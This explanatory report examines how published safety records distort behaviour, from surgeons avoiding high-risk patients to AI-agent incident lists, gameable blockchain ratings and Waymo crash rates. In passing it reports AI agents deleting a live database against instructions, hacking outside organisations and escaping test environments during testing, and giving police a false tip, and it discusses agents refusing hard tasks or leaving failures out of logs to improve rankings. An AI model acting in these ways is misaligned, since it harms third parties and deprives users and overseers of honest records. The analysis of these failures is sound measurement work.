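Green and Wintfeld argued in 1995 that hospitals had begun to record more risk factors after the programme started. This would raise expected deaths and so lower the adjusted rate, but expected deaths would have to rise by about 70% to explain the whole 41% fall.

Chassin and colleagues answered that the department had audited samples of the data against medical records in 1989 and every year from 1992. Expected death rates calculated from the audited data did not differ significantly from those calculated from the hospitals' submissions. This is good evidence that hospitals did not widely invent risk factors, but it is weaker for 1990 and 1991, when the annual audits had not yet begun. The audits also would not detect doctors who had started writing more in the medical notes.

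Unadjusted deaths are more informative here. *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) compared New York's Medicare patients with those in the rest of the country. Between 1987 and 1992, the unadjusted death rate within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% in New York and by 19% nationally. Recording cannot explain this difference. But New York's rate fell by only about 17% relative to the national rate, much less than 41%. The figures also cover only patients who had surgery, so New York's surgeons could have improved their results by operating on healthier people.

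### Dranove and colleagues on who had surgery

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested this by also following patients who did not have surgery. They used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 for about 1.77 million elderly heart-attack patients, some of whom later had a bypass, and about 970,000 bypass patients. Heart attacks are emergencies, so hospitals have little opportunity to choose which of these patients to admit, whereas most bypass operations are planned and a surgeon can decline them.

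The researchers measured how ill patients were by the average spending on their hospital care in the previous year, which a surgeon cannot change by recording more risk factors.

| Patients and place | Earlier spending, 1990 | Earlier spending, 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart attack, all other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |
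| Bypass, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass, all other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
| Bypass, Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | $5,015 | $4,934 | −1.6% |

Heart-attack patients' health changed in much the same way everywhere, but in the two states that published, the patients who had bypass surgery were healthier than before. After adjusting for national trends and hospital characteristics, Dranove and colleagues estimated that publication led to a group of bypass patients who had used about 4% to 5% less hospital care before their surgery.

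Peterson and colleagues had found that bypass surgery after a heart attack became more common in New York, and concluded that publication had not limited access. Dranove and colleagues also found an increase of 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points on a base of 13.1%, but only among patients who had not been in hospital during the previous year. The average could therefore rise without any benefit to sicker patients.

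The results for deaths resemble those for the hospital that turned patients away. Publication appeared to lower the one-year death rate among bypass patients by about one percentage point. Heart-attack patients as a whole showed no such improvement, and there was weak evidence that their death rate rose by 0.45 points from a base of 33%. Among heart-attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about two points and repeat heart attacks by about half a point.

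These increases are surprisingly large. The bypass rate for sicker patients hardly changed in the main analysis, and their use of angioplasty, which opens a blocked artery with a balloon, fell by only 1.5 to 1.7 points. Even if every lost angioplasty had caused a readmission, that would not explain the full increase in heart failure. Dranove and colleagues suggest that delays and other changes in care contributed. The main pattern held when they used neighbouring states as the comparison and when they included a separate time trend for New York and Pennsylvania. However, only these two states had published, and something else could have changed in both. The evidence that surgeons chose healthier patients is stronger than the evidence about how much harm this did.

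Some of the sorting may have helped by sending sicker patients to teaching hospitals, if those hospitals are better at difficult surgery. After publication, bypass patients at teaching hospitals in the two states were about as ill as before, while those at other hospitals had 11% to 17% less hospital use before admission than earlier patients. Dranove and colleagues also point out that their data cover at most four years of publication, which may be too short for weak surgeons to leave or for hospitals to invest in better care.

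Surgeons' own accounts support the finding that they selected healthier patients. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier bypass candidates because of the reports, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

### Did New York send its sickest patients away?

Omoigui and colleagues (1996) looked for patients who had left New York for surgery at the Cleveland Clinic, a large heart centre in Ohio. They reviewed 9,442 bypass operations there between 1989 and 1993, of which 482 were on New Yorkers. Of the New Yorkers, 44.0% had already had open-heart surgery, compared with 21.5% of patients from Ohio and 37.4% of those from other states. The death rate was 5.2% for New Yorkers, 2.9% for Ohio patients and 3.1% for those from other states. There were no such differences in outcome among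 American patients from 1980 to 1988.

Peterson and colleagues found that the share of elderly New Yorkers who left the state for a bypass fell from 12.5% in 1987 to 11.3% in 1992. This is compatible with the result from Omoigui and colleagues, because fewer patients could have left while those who did were sicker. But Omoigui and colleagues studied a single hospital, whose reputation for repeat operations may have been growing. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance*, a review by Rankin, Brand and Wiznia (2020), reports that more comprehensive studies a few years later did not find that New York was diverting high-risk patients to Cleveland.

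A better test would compare the health of all New Yorkers who had a bypass, in or out of the state, before and after publication. Dranove and colleagues came close. In their analysis of individual heart-attack patients, they classified patients by where they lived, so a New Yorker who had surgery in Cleveland still counted as a New Yorker.

### Artery-opening procedures after a heart attack

Several states later published results for percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), a term for angioplasty and similar procedures. Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues (2012), in *Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes*, used data on about 98,000 Medicare patients from 2002 to 2010 to compare heart-attack patients in New York, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts with those in seven nearby states that did not publish results.

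In 2010, 37.7% of patients in the publishing states had PCI, compared with 42.7% in the others. The gap was similar for patients whose hearts had stopped or could no longer pump enough blood (41.5% compared with 46.7%). A doctor worried about a published death rate would have most reason to avoid these patients.

States may differ for many reasons, so the change in Massachusetts, which began publishing during the study, is a better test.

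| Patients | Period | PCI in Massachusetts | PCI in non-publishing states |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heart attacks | Before publication | 40.6% | 41.8% |
| All heart attacks | After publication | 41.1% | 45.6% |
| Heart stopped or failing to pump | Before publication | 44.2% | 36.6% |
| Heart stopped or failing to pump | After publication | 43.9% | 44.8% |

Doctors in Massachusetts used PCI about as often after publication as before, while doctors elsewhere used it more. Publication may have prevented a similar rise in Massachusetts, or the other states may have been catching up on the sickest patients, for whom they had used PCI much less often than Massachusetts.

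Overall death rates did not differ between states that published and states that did not. Doctors in the publishing states may have been avoiding procedures that would not have helped, but the study could also have missed a modest harm. If PCI would have saved one in 20 of the patients who missed out, a gap of five percentage points in its use would raise the overall death rate by only 0.25 percentage points, too little for a study of this size to detect reliably.

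### The British evidence

British data gave less support to the fear that surgeons would avoid high-risk patients. In *Has the publication of cardiac surgery outcome data been associated with changes in practice* (2007), Bridgewater, Grayson and colleagues studied 25,730 patients who had a first bypass operation under 30 surgeons. They compared the four years before and after April 2001 because that year a public inquiry called for publication and a private organisation then published hospitals' death rates.

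The number of high-risk patients rose from 449 to 547 a year, from 14.1% to 16.8% of the total. The number at very high risk was steady, at 41 and then 47 a year. From the first year of the study to the last, the death rate fell from 2.4% to 1.8% while the expected death rate rose from 3.0% to 3.5%, so the ratio of observed to expected deaths fell by about 36%. Even if all of the rise in expected deaths came from more complete recording, the death rate still fell by 25%. At least part of the added risk was probably real, since the patients' median age rose from 63 to 65.

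These results make a large retreat from risky surgery unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. Bridgewater and colleagues had no data on patients whom surgeons turned down and no comparison region without publication. If doctors referred more high-risk patients over time, surgeons could have refused more of them while also operating on more. Two risk factors, earlier bypass surgery and a very weak heart, became less common among patients who had surgery. Either might lead a cautious surgeon to refuse a patient, but the growing use of PCI could also explain the decline.

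The dates are a more serious problem. British newspapers first published named surgeons' death rates in March 2005, the last month of the study. The "after" period therefore mostly tests the effect of publishing hospitals' results and of surgeons expecting their own to be published next. Surgeons may also have changed their behaviour during the "before" period, because 90% of the British heart surgeons surveyed in 2000 thought colleagues were already avoiding high-risk cases in anticipation of publication.

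Rankin and colleagues describe a British study of surgery for aortic aneurysms, dangerous swellings of the body's main artery. After surgeon-level reporting began, the number of operations rose, but patients' age, aneurysm size and exercise test results did not change significantly. Surgeons can't easily exaggerate these measurements, so a change in recording is unlikely to explain the findings. Yet in a separate survey, 86.6% of British heart surgeons believed that monitoring individual death rates had led surgeons to avoid some patients. Surgeons may overestimate how often their colleagues turn patients away, or the refusals may be too few to change the averages.

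### Where better care might come from

The improvement in New York does not seem to have come from patients choosing better hospitals. Chassin and colleagues report that hospitals with significantly high death rates treated 8.7% of bypass patients in 1989 and 9.5% in 1993. According to MDedge, a medical news service, Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein found that the published ratings had no effect on hospitals' market share in data from 1989 to 2002, but that surgeons with poor ratings were more likely to stop practising. Some of those surgeons were probably just unlucky, although losing low-rated surgeons could still improve care on average.

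Hospitals may also improve because they see their own results, whether or not the public does. Bridgewater and colleagues cite American programmes in which death rates fell after surgeons received private feedback. Surgeons in northwest England also received such feedback, so the researchers could not separate its effect from that of publication. If private feedback accounts for most of the gain, publication gives surgeons a reason to avoid difficult patients and adds little improvement.

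A Japanese study, *Hospital quality reporting and improvement in quality of care*, matched 135 hospitals that joined a government reporting project with 135 similar ones that did not. Joining made no detectable difference to the trend in heart-attack deaths. The odds ratio was 0.98, but its interval, from 0.80 to 1.22, is consistent with either a worthwhile benefit or a comparable harm.

### What an AI operator might do

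Operators of AI agents could respond to published safety records in similar ways, though this is an inference from the surgical studies. The pressure would be greatest on operators of new agents, because a single failure changes a new agent's estimate the most. With the group average of 2% and strength of 50 used earlier, one failure in an agent's first ten interactions doubles its estimated failure rate from 1.7% to 3.3%. One more failure for agent D, which has 300 interactions, raises its estimate only from 2.0% to 2.3%.

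For AI agents, the simplest response to a published ranking would be to refuse hard tasks. As with surgery, the effect on safety depends on what happens to the refused work. If an agent refuses to handle a disputed refund, the customer may get a competent member of staff or turn to a less careful agent.

An operator could also have its agent hand a task to a person when a failure looks likely. Suppose an agent fails on 30 of 1,000 requests, and 15 of those failures are among the 100 hardest. If it hands over those 100, its recorded failure rate falls from 3.0% to 1.7% (15 in 900). If staff then fail on only five of the 100, customers experience 20 failures instead of 30, so the service is safer. But if the agent hands over only after making a mistake that staff cannot undo, customers still experience 30 failures while its record shows 15. A publisher can distinguish these cases by following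 each request from first message to final result, whoever finishes it.

Dranove and colleagues similarly suggested that hospital reports cover everyone with an illness, not just those who had an operation. For an AI agent, the equivalent group is every request that reaches the operator, so refused tasks need to stay in the log.

AI operators would have more freedom than surgeons in what they record. A hospital can exaggerate a patient's risk, but it can hardly hide a death. An AI operator could label ordinary tasks as hard and also leave failures out of the log, for example by not counting a wrong payment that staff reversed the same day. Comparing the logs with payment records or customers' complaints would catch some of this. If the logged failure rate falls after publication while reversed payments and complaints per request stay the same, the operator has probably changed what it records.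 Without such a check, ranking agents by logged failures would favour operators that leave failures out.

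## Incident lists and user ratings of AI agents

Few operators of AI agents publish logs that show both how often an agent failed and how much it was used. A buyer who wants a record of an agent's performance in the field usually has to rely on incident lists, which count failures without counting use, or on user ratings, which may not be based on any real interaction.

### The Agent Incident Registry

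*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, press reports and court records, and merged 115 duplicates. Every record has a supporting quotation, and the registry separates real harm from demonstrations that harm was possible. The harm records include a July 2025 case in which a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions to change nothing. When researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data, the registry classed it as a demonstration because no customer is known to have lost anything.

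The main group contains 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Harm occurred in 81 of them (24%), with a 95% interval of 20–29% if the records are independent. But records from the same website tend to be alike. The largest source, an independent research site, supplied 75 of the records, and none of those involved harm. Kumar and colleagues therefore recalculated the interval by drawing whole websites at random instead of single records. It widened to 15–38%, about as wide as 50 independent records would give.

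Even the wider interval describes published records, not an agent's chance of causing harm. The harm share depends mostly on how events become public, as the full set of 487 shows:

| How the event became public | Records | Records with harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Researcher or vendor disclosed a flaw | 199 | 2 |
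| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

If researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations, the main group's harm share would fall from 24% to 19% without any agent becoming safer.

Kumar and colleagues decline to estimate failure rates or rank vendors because they don't know how many agents were in use or how many tasks the agents did. Vendors with well-developed disclosure programmes also appear more often in the records, and the news rarely covers safeguards that work. One record can represent a single victim or a whole campaign. The researchers' employer sells agent-security products, so they had little commercial reason to play down the figures.

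They recommend using the registry to design tests instead. InjecAgent, a widely used set of 1,054 security tests, contains only cases in which an attacker plants an instruction, so it would miss all 92 failures that had no attacker.

### Harm and autonomy

In the main group, the harm share rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous agents. This rise does not by itself show that autonomy makes agents more dangerous. The table separates field events (attacks in real use and failures with no attacker) from all other records.

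| Autonomy shown in the event | Harm, all records | Harm, field events | Harm, disclosures and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| A person approves key actions | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

At every level of autonomy, field events usually involve harm, and disclosures and demonstrations hardly ever do. Field events make up 56% of the records for fully autonomous agents but only 8% of those for assistants, which accounts for most of the difference in harm shares. Kumar and colleagues also directly standardised the full set of records, giving each level the same mix of disclosure routes. The harm shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, although the second figure depends heavily on three records.

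The similar shares don't show that autonomy is harmless either. If fully autonomous agents caused harm ten times as often per task as assistants, and researchers also published ten times as many demonstrations against them per task, the harm shares would be identical. Detecting the difference would require a count of tasks at each level of autonomy.

### Checking and rebuilding reported incidents

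A list can also be wrong about what happened. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a system of AI agents that checked 253 incident reports against the most detailed sources available. It confirmed 168 as recorded and 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. One of those two said an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. Correcting the name of a model moves an incident from one agent's record to another's, which can change both agents' ranks when records are short.

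Wang and colleagues found 199 incidents suitable for rebuilding as tests. Of these, 89 were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products, and all but one involved an adversary. Another 72 had caused harm in the real world, and 62 of those had no attacker. In those 62, the agents were doing what their users had asked but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one. An incident count that combines the two groups partly measures which products security researchers choose to attack.

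Reconstructing incidents makes it possible to measure how often agents fail out of a known number of sessions, a total that incident lists lack. In 108 reconstructions of 96 incidents, five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions, but in at most 1% when the suspected cause was absent. The models' ranking depended on the kind of incident. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest failure rate when there was an attacker (13%), while GPT-5.6-luna had the lowest when there was none (20%, against 26% for Sonnet). The situations were chosen because an agent had already failed in them, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the models would fail at ordinary work.

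### Felony Bench and the missing exposure

Felony Bench is a satirical website that counts, by company, real incidents in which AI agents affected third parties without permission. In August 2026 it showed 8 each for Anthropic and OpenAI, 1 for Meta, and 0 for Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot. A reader could easily mistake the chart for a safety ranking with Google and Moonshot at the top.

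The number of incidents a company can expect to have on such a list is

exposure × failure rate × share noticed × share published.

Only the failure rate measures safety, and the other three can easily outweigh it:

| | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| Failure rate | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Share of failures noticed | 80% | 20% |
| Share of those published | 75% | 20% |
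| Expected incidents on the list | 60 | 2 |

Company Y's models fail five times as often, but company X has 30 times as many incidents on the list.

Most of the exposure in Felony Bench came from testing rather than ordinary use. Only one of the 17 incidents came from everyday use, when an assistant cancelled other people's gym classes. Six came from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so a developer whose models the institute had not tested could not have had any of them. According to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), the developers had deliberately relaxed safeguards in some tests to see what the models could do. Replaying an incident under controlled conditions, as the institute later did with one of these, is a better way to find out what caused it.

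Felony Bench's totals also depend on its counting rules, which are reasonable enough. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute documented 19 actions by the two companies' models. Felony Bench counted these as six incidents. It counted one OpenAI episode, the breach of the AI company Hugging Face, as five incidents because the agents also broke into accounts at four other companies. It left out an incident involving Moonshot's Kimi K3 because it counts an escape from a test environment only if the agent affects someone outside.

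Anthropic found three of its eight incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 of its own test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. That is about one incident in 47,000 runs. A company whose models failed at the same rate but that reviewed only 10,000 runs would have an 81% chance of finding no incidents, and one that reviewed no runs would certainly find none. A chart of incident counts may not show these differences in search effort.

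A gap of eight to zero would be unlikely if the two companies had equal exposure and search effort and the incidents were independent. The chance that all eight would fall on the same company would be under 1%. If one company instead had ten times as much exposure as the other, the chance that all eight would fall on it would be 47%. The incidents also aren't independent, because five of OpenAI's eight came from one episode.

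### Companies that disclose more look worse

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 24 came from public documents. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, accounted for 21, and an OpenAI blog post accounted for the other three. This sevenfold difference mainly reflects how much detail each company published, rather than how safe its agents are. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

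News coverage also affects which incidents are listed. The OECD describes its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* as an automated monitor of media discourse, so an agent from a famous company is likely to appear in it more often than an obscure agent that fails in the same way.

OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September 2026, the earliest from the previous October. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company did so voluntarily and will publish future incidents within six business days if they are straightforward and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. An OpenAI researcher told them that the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. If competitors don't adopt similar deadlines, OpenAI's count will probably rise faster than theirs even if its models become safer. Anthropic also disclosed further incidents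 that autumn, including one in which Claude sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops*.

Ten days after OpenAI's disclosure, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken problematic steps. Five weeks earlier, Felony Bench had counted 17. Most of the difference must come from a wider definition and a more thorough search, because the new total includes failed attempts and episodes inside the companies' own tests. Most of the episodes are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

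Mills also notes that the companies conduct at least hundreds of thousands of test runs. Twenty thousand episodes would be 4% of 500,000 runs but 0.2% of 10 million. The total also includes episodes from real use, and nobody has published how many real uses there were, so it can't be converted into a failure rate.

A percentage reported with the test conditions is more informative. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs on a task that was impossible to complete without escaping. A buyer could compare that figure with another developer's only if both developers had used the same test.

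### Ratings on public registries

User ratings come from customers rather than developers. The largest open experiment with them is ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains and letting clients rate them. Xiong and colleagues collected every rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
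| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings per rated agent | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after their removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The averages leave out agents with no ratings. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis by OB-David on a developers' forum, found that 95% of agents on Ethereum had no reviewer by June 2026 and only 0.1% had more than four. The ratings are also far from independent. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers submitted more than 29,000 ratings. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) found that a single address had submitted 65.8% of the ratings for the first 10,000 agents, so one reviewer's habits could determine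 most of the scores.

The numbers also don't share a scale. The standard lets reviewers record almost anything, including scores out of 5 or 100, yes-or-no answers, response times and revenue in dollars. Even ratings with the same label can use different scales. Ratings labelled "review" on Ethereum had a median of 4, but a quarter of them were 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100. An agent that received 5 out of 5 from one client and 90 out of 100 from another would have a meaningless average of 47.5.

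A safety record also needs evidence that an interaction took place. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Unrated interactions do not appear, so even honest ratings would not show how many interactions an agent had.

### The price of a good reputation

An agent's owner may not rate it, but the rule applies only to the owner's registered address, and anyone can open another. Suppose an agent has n ratings averaging m out of 100, and its owner wants to raise the average to a target τ. Xiong and colleagues calculate the number of perfect ratings needed as

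k = n × (τ − m)/(100 − τ), rounded up.

An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four fake ratings of 100 to reach 90, which would cost about one cent on Base. For the median agent on each blockchain, one fake rating was enough. The registries don't limit ratings to 100, so a single extreme rating can shift an average further. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce the average of the most-rated agent, which has 1,552 ratings, from 99.9 to zero.

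To look for manipulation, Xiong and colleagues traced who first funded each reviewer's account and flagged reviewers with the same funding source. A company that sets up accounts for unrelated customers could leave the same trace, so shared funding doesn't prove fraud. But the largest groups also went through long lists of agents giving repeated scores with the same labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. Without the flagged reviewers, only about 1% of registered agents on BNB Smart Chain, 4% on Ethereum and 7% on Base would have any rating.

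Among agents that had unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. A buyer therefore couldn't correct for flagged ratings by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

### Why shrinkage does not correct fabricated data

Shrinkage accounts for chance but not for fabricated interactions, which make a record longer without making it more informative. The model therefore gives the record more weight, although the fabrication is a reason to give it less.

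Agent C has one failure in ten interactions and an estimated failure rate of 3.3%. If its operator adds 500 invented clean interactions, the estimate falls to (1 + 1)/(50 + 510), or 0.4%, and the weight on the agent's own record rises from 17% to 91%. At Base's price for a rating, the invented interactions would cost about $1.35. A rival could raise agent B's estimate from 1.1% to 11% by adding ten invented failures to its 40 clean interactions. If many operators invented interactions, they would also distort the group average towards which the estimates for agents with genuine records shrink.

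Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median rating instead of the average, limiting each reviewer's influence and requiring evidence of a real interaction. A median resists a few false ratings, but if an agent has only two honest ratings, three false ones can determine the median. Limits on each reviewer fail if one person can pose as a hundred reviewers. Requiring a verified payment is more promising because it raises the cost of each fake rating, though an operator could still buy its own cheap services. Evidence that the agent did the work correctly would have to come from someone other than the operator.

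### Starting again under a new name

An operator can also abandon a bad record by registering the same agent again as a new one. Suppose an agent has six failures in 60 interactions. With the group average of 2% and strength of 50 used earlier, its estimated failure rate is 6.4%. Registering it again returns the estimate to 2%. Any operator whose agent has an estimated failure rate above the group average would gain from doing this.

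Registration is cheap enough to make this practical. Xiong and colleagues found one Ethereum transaction that registered 182 agents. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that the total number of registered agents across blockchain-based markets had passed 550,000 by October 2026.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that when people in an online community can easily change their names, the community has to distrust newcomers, because otherwise cheats would return under new names. This disadvantages honest newcomers. The same problem arises when AI agents can take new identities. Suppose 800 of 1,000 new identities belong to genuinely new agents with a 2% failure rate, and the other 200 belong to old agents with a 10% rate. The average failure rate for a new identity is then 3.6%. Assigning that rate to every new identity removes much of the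 benefit of starting again, but it makes the genuinely new agents look almost twice as likely to fail as they are.

Friedman and Resnick also considered entry fees and identifiers that each person can obtain only once. Zhang and colleagues' proposed payment system charges new providers a fee and limits how much honest buyers can lose to dishonest ones, however many identities the dishonest ones create. Because that system controls losses and doesn't measure safety, it would be more useful for a safety record to verify the operator's legal identity and attach every new agent to the operator's record, so that the agent's safety estimate starts near the average for that operator's other agents.

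Operators can acquire good records as well as discard bad ones, because an ERC-8004 identity keeps its ratings when it changes owner. Liu found that 1,816 of the first 10,000 agents changed owner in roughly two weeks. Many of these transfers were probably platforms handing identities to their customers, but nothing prevents an owner from selling an identity with a clean record to someone with a worse agent.

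### What developers disclose and what the law requires

Official documents do little to fill the gaps. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 30 prominent agents for eight kinds of information about safety and evaluation. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23.

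Eight of the 30 agents had known incidents or reported security concerns. One was Anthropic's Claude Code, the only agent with information in all eight safety categories. For the other 22, the lack of known incidents could mean that they were safe, little used or poorly documented. Six of the 30 make their web traffic look like an ordinary person's browser, so a website owner who suffers damage from one of them may never learn that an agent was responsible.

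Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing incident reports do not contain enough information to explain why agents fail, and they call for details such as the user's prompts. Those details would help explain a failure, but ranking agents would also require knowing how much each one was used.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. Each report must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a short description, but neither law requires developers to say how many tasks their models performed. The laws cover only severe events, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, so a wrongly paid refund or a deleted database would usually not qualify. California keeps the individual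 reports confidential and plans to publish only anonymised summaries, so the public could not compare companies even if the reports included task counts.

Regulators could ask developers to add the number of tasks their agents completed in the same period, broken down by type of work. Some robotaxi companies already publish the miles their cars drive, which lets others calculate the cars' crash rates.

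## Robotaxi crash rates by company and city

Waymo publishes how many miles its cars drive in each city without a human driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires every company with self-driving cars to report their crashes. Together, these sources provide the crash counts and mileage needed to calculate a crash rate for an AI agent in ordinary use.

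### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies often filed several reports on one crash, and removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The study excluded 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate touching a car. It excluded two more because their descriptions were unusable, which left 736.

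Most of the 736 crashes were too minor to compare with human crashes, because statistics on human crashes include only those reported to the police, and about half never are. The researchers therefore read every description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash, ignoring damage to the car's expensive sensors. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and kept both groups, 22% of the total. Waymo's cars were in 89 of the 159 crashes they kept, 64 of them with no human driver.

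Waymo's driverless cars covered 49.96 million miles in that time, so the rate is 64/49.96, or 1.28 crashes per million miles. If crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the exact 95% interval is 1.0 to 1.6. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval of 60% to 75%.

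The human average gives more weight to Los Angeles than Waymo's own driving does, but this hardly affects the comparison. At each city's human crash rate, Waymo's miles would have produced 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

The choice of which crashes to count matters much more:

| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Crashes per million miles | 95% interval | Compared with human drivers |
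|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of those among the 736 | 372 | 7.4 | 6.7 to 8.2 | 83% more |
| Yes or maybe police-reportable | 64 | 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 68% fewer |
| Yes only | 25 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 88% fewer |

The three intervals don't overlap. More miles would narrow them all but wouldn't show which definition is right. Counting all 372 is clearly unfair to Waymo, because the human figure leaves out most minor bumps, but choosing between the other two definitions is a matter of judgement.

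However, the main conclusion would hold even if the researchers had misjudged many of the crashes. Waymo would match the human rate only if about 139 of the 308 crashes they rejected (45%) were of a kind that people normally report. Across all companies, only 16% of the rejected crashes had recorded police involvement. Adding 16% of Waymo's rejected crashes back to its total would still leave it with 44% fewer crashes than human drivers.

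The injury result looks even better, with 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Avoiding injuries this way benefits the public, but it isn't evidence of better driving.

### Four cities and two crashes in Austin

The study's appendix gives crashes and miles for each city. The intervals below treat the human crash rate as known because it is based on tens of thousands of crashes.

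| City | Waymo crashes | Million miles | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer | 66% to 84% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.17 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer | 37% to 89% fewer |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer | 4% to 58% fewer |
| Austin | 2 | 0.555 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more | 87% fewer to 274% more |

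Waymo had two crashes in Austin, which Carscoops singled out in the headline *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). Average human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes over the same distance. With one crash fewer, Waymo would have had 48% fewer crashes than human drivers, and with one more, 55% more. Even if Waymo's cars were as safe in Austin as they are overall, they would have had a 14% chance of two or more crashes there.

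A hierarchical model would combine Austin's record with those of the other cities, where the same company runs the same software. The other cities' ratios of observed to expected crashes average about 0.4, and the spread between them suggests giving that average a weight of roughly six expected crashes. Austin's estimated ratio is then (0.4 × 6 + 2)/(6 + 1.93), or 0.55, which is 45% fewer crashes than human drivers. The 95% interval runs from 84% fewer to 18% more. Three cities are too few to estimate the weight precisely, but halving or doubling it changes the estimate only to 35% or 51% fewer.

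Later data favour the shrunken estimate over the raw one. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21.1 million driverless miles in Austin, with about 11 injury crashes. That is 0.52 per million miles, 84% below the human benchmark of 3.25. This is an imperfect test of the earlier estimate because it counts only injury crashes and Waymo calculated the benchmark.

### Which human drivers?

San Francisco's result is less certain than its 25 crashes suggest. Waymo did 84% of its San Francisco driving in 2024, but the human rate in the table averages 2022 to 2024. In 2024 the official mileage for the area rose by more than a quarter while the number of crashes barely changed, so the human rate fell from 2.72 to 2.03. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error in the data or a change in how the state reports mileage. They say this did not affect their conclusions, which is true of the overall result. In San Francisco,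 however, if Waymo's miles are matched to the human rate year by year, Waymo has 27% fewer crashes than the human rate predicts instead of 35% fewer, with an interval from 53% fewer to 8% more.

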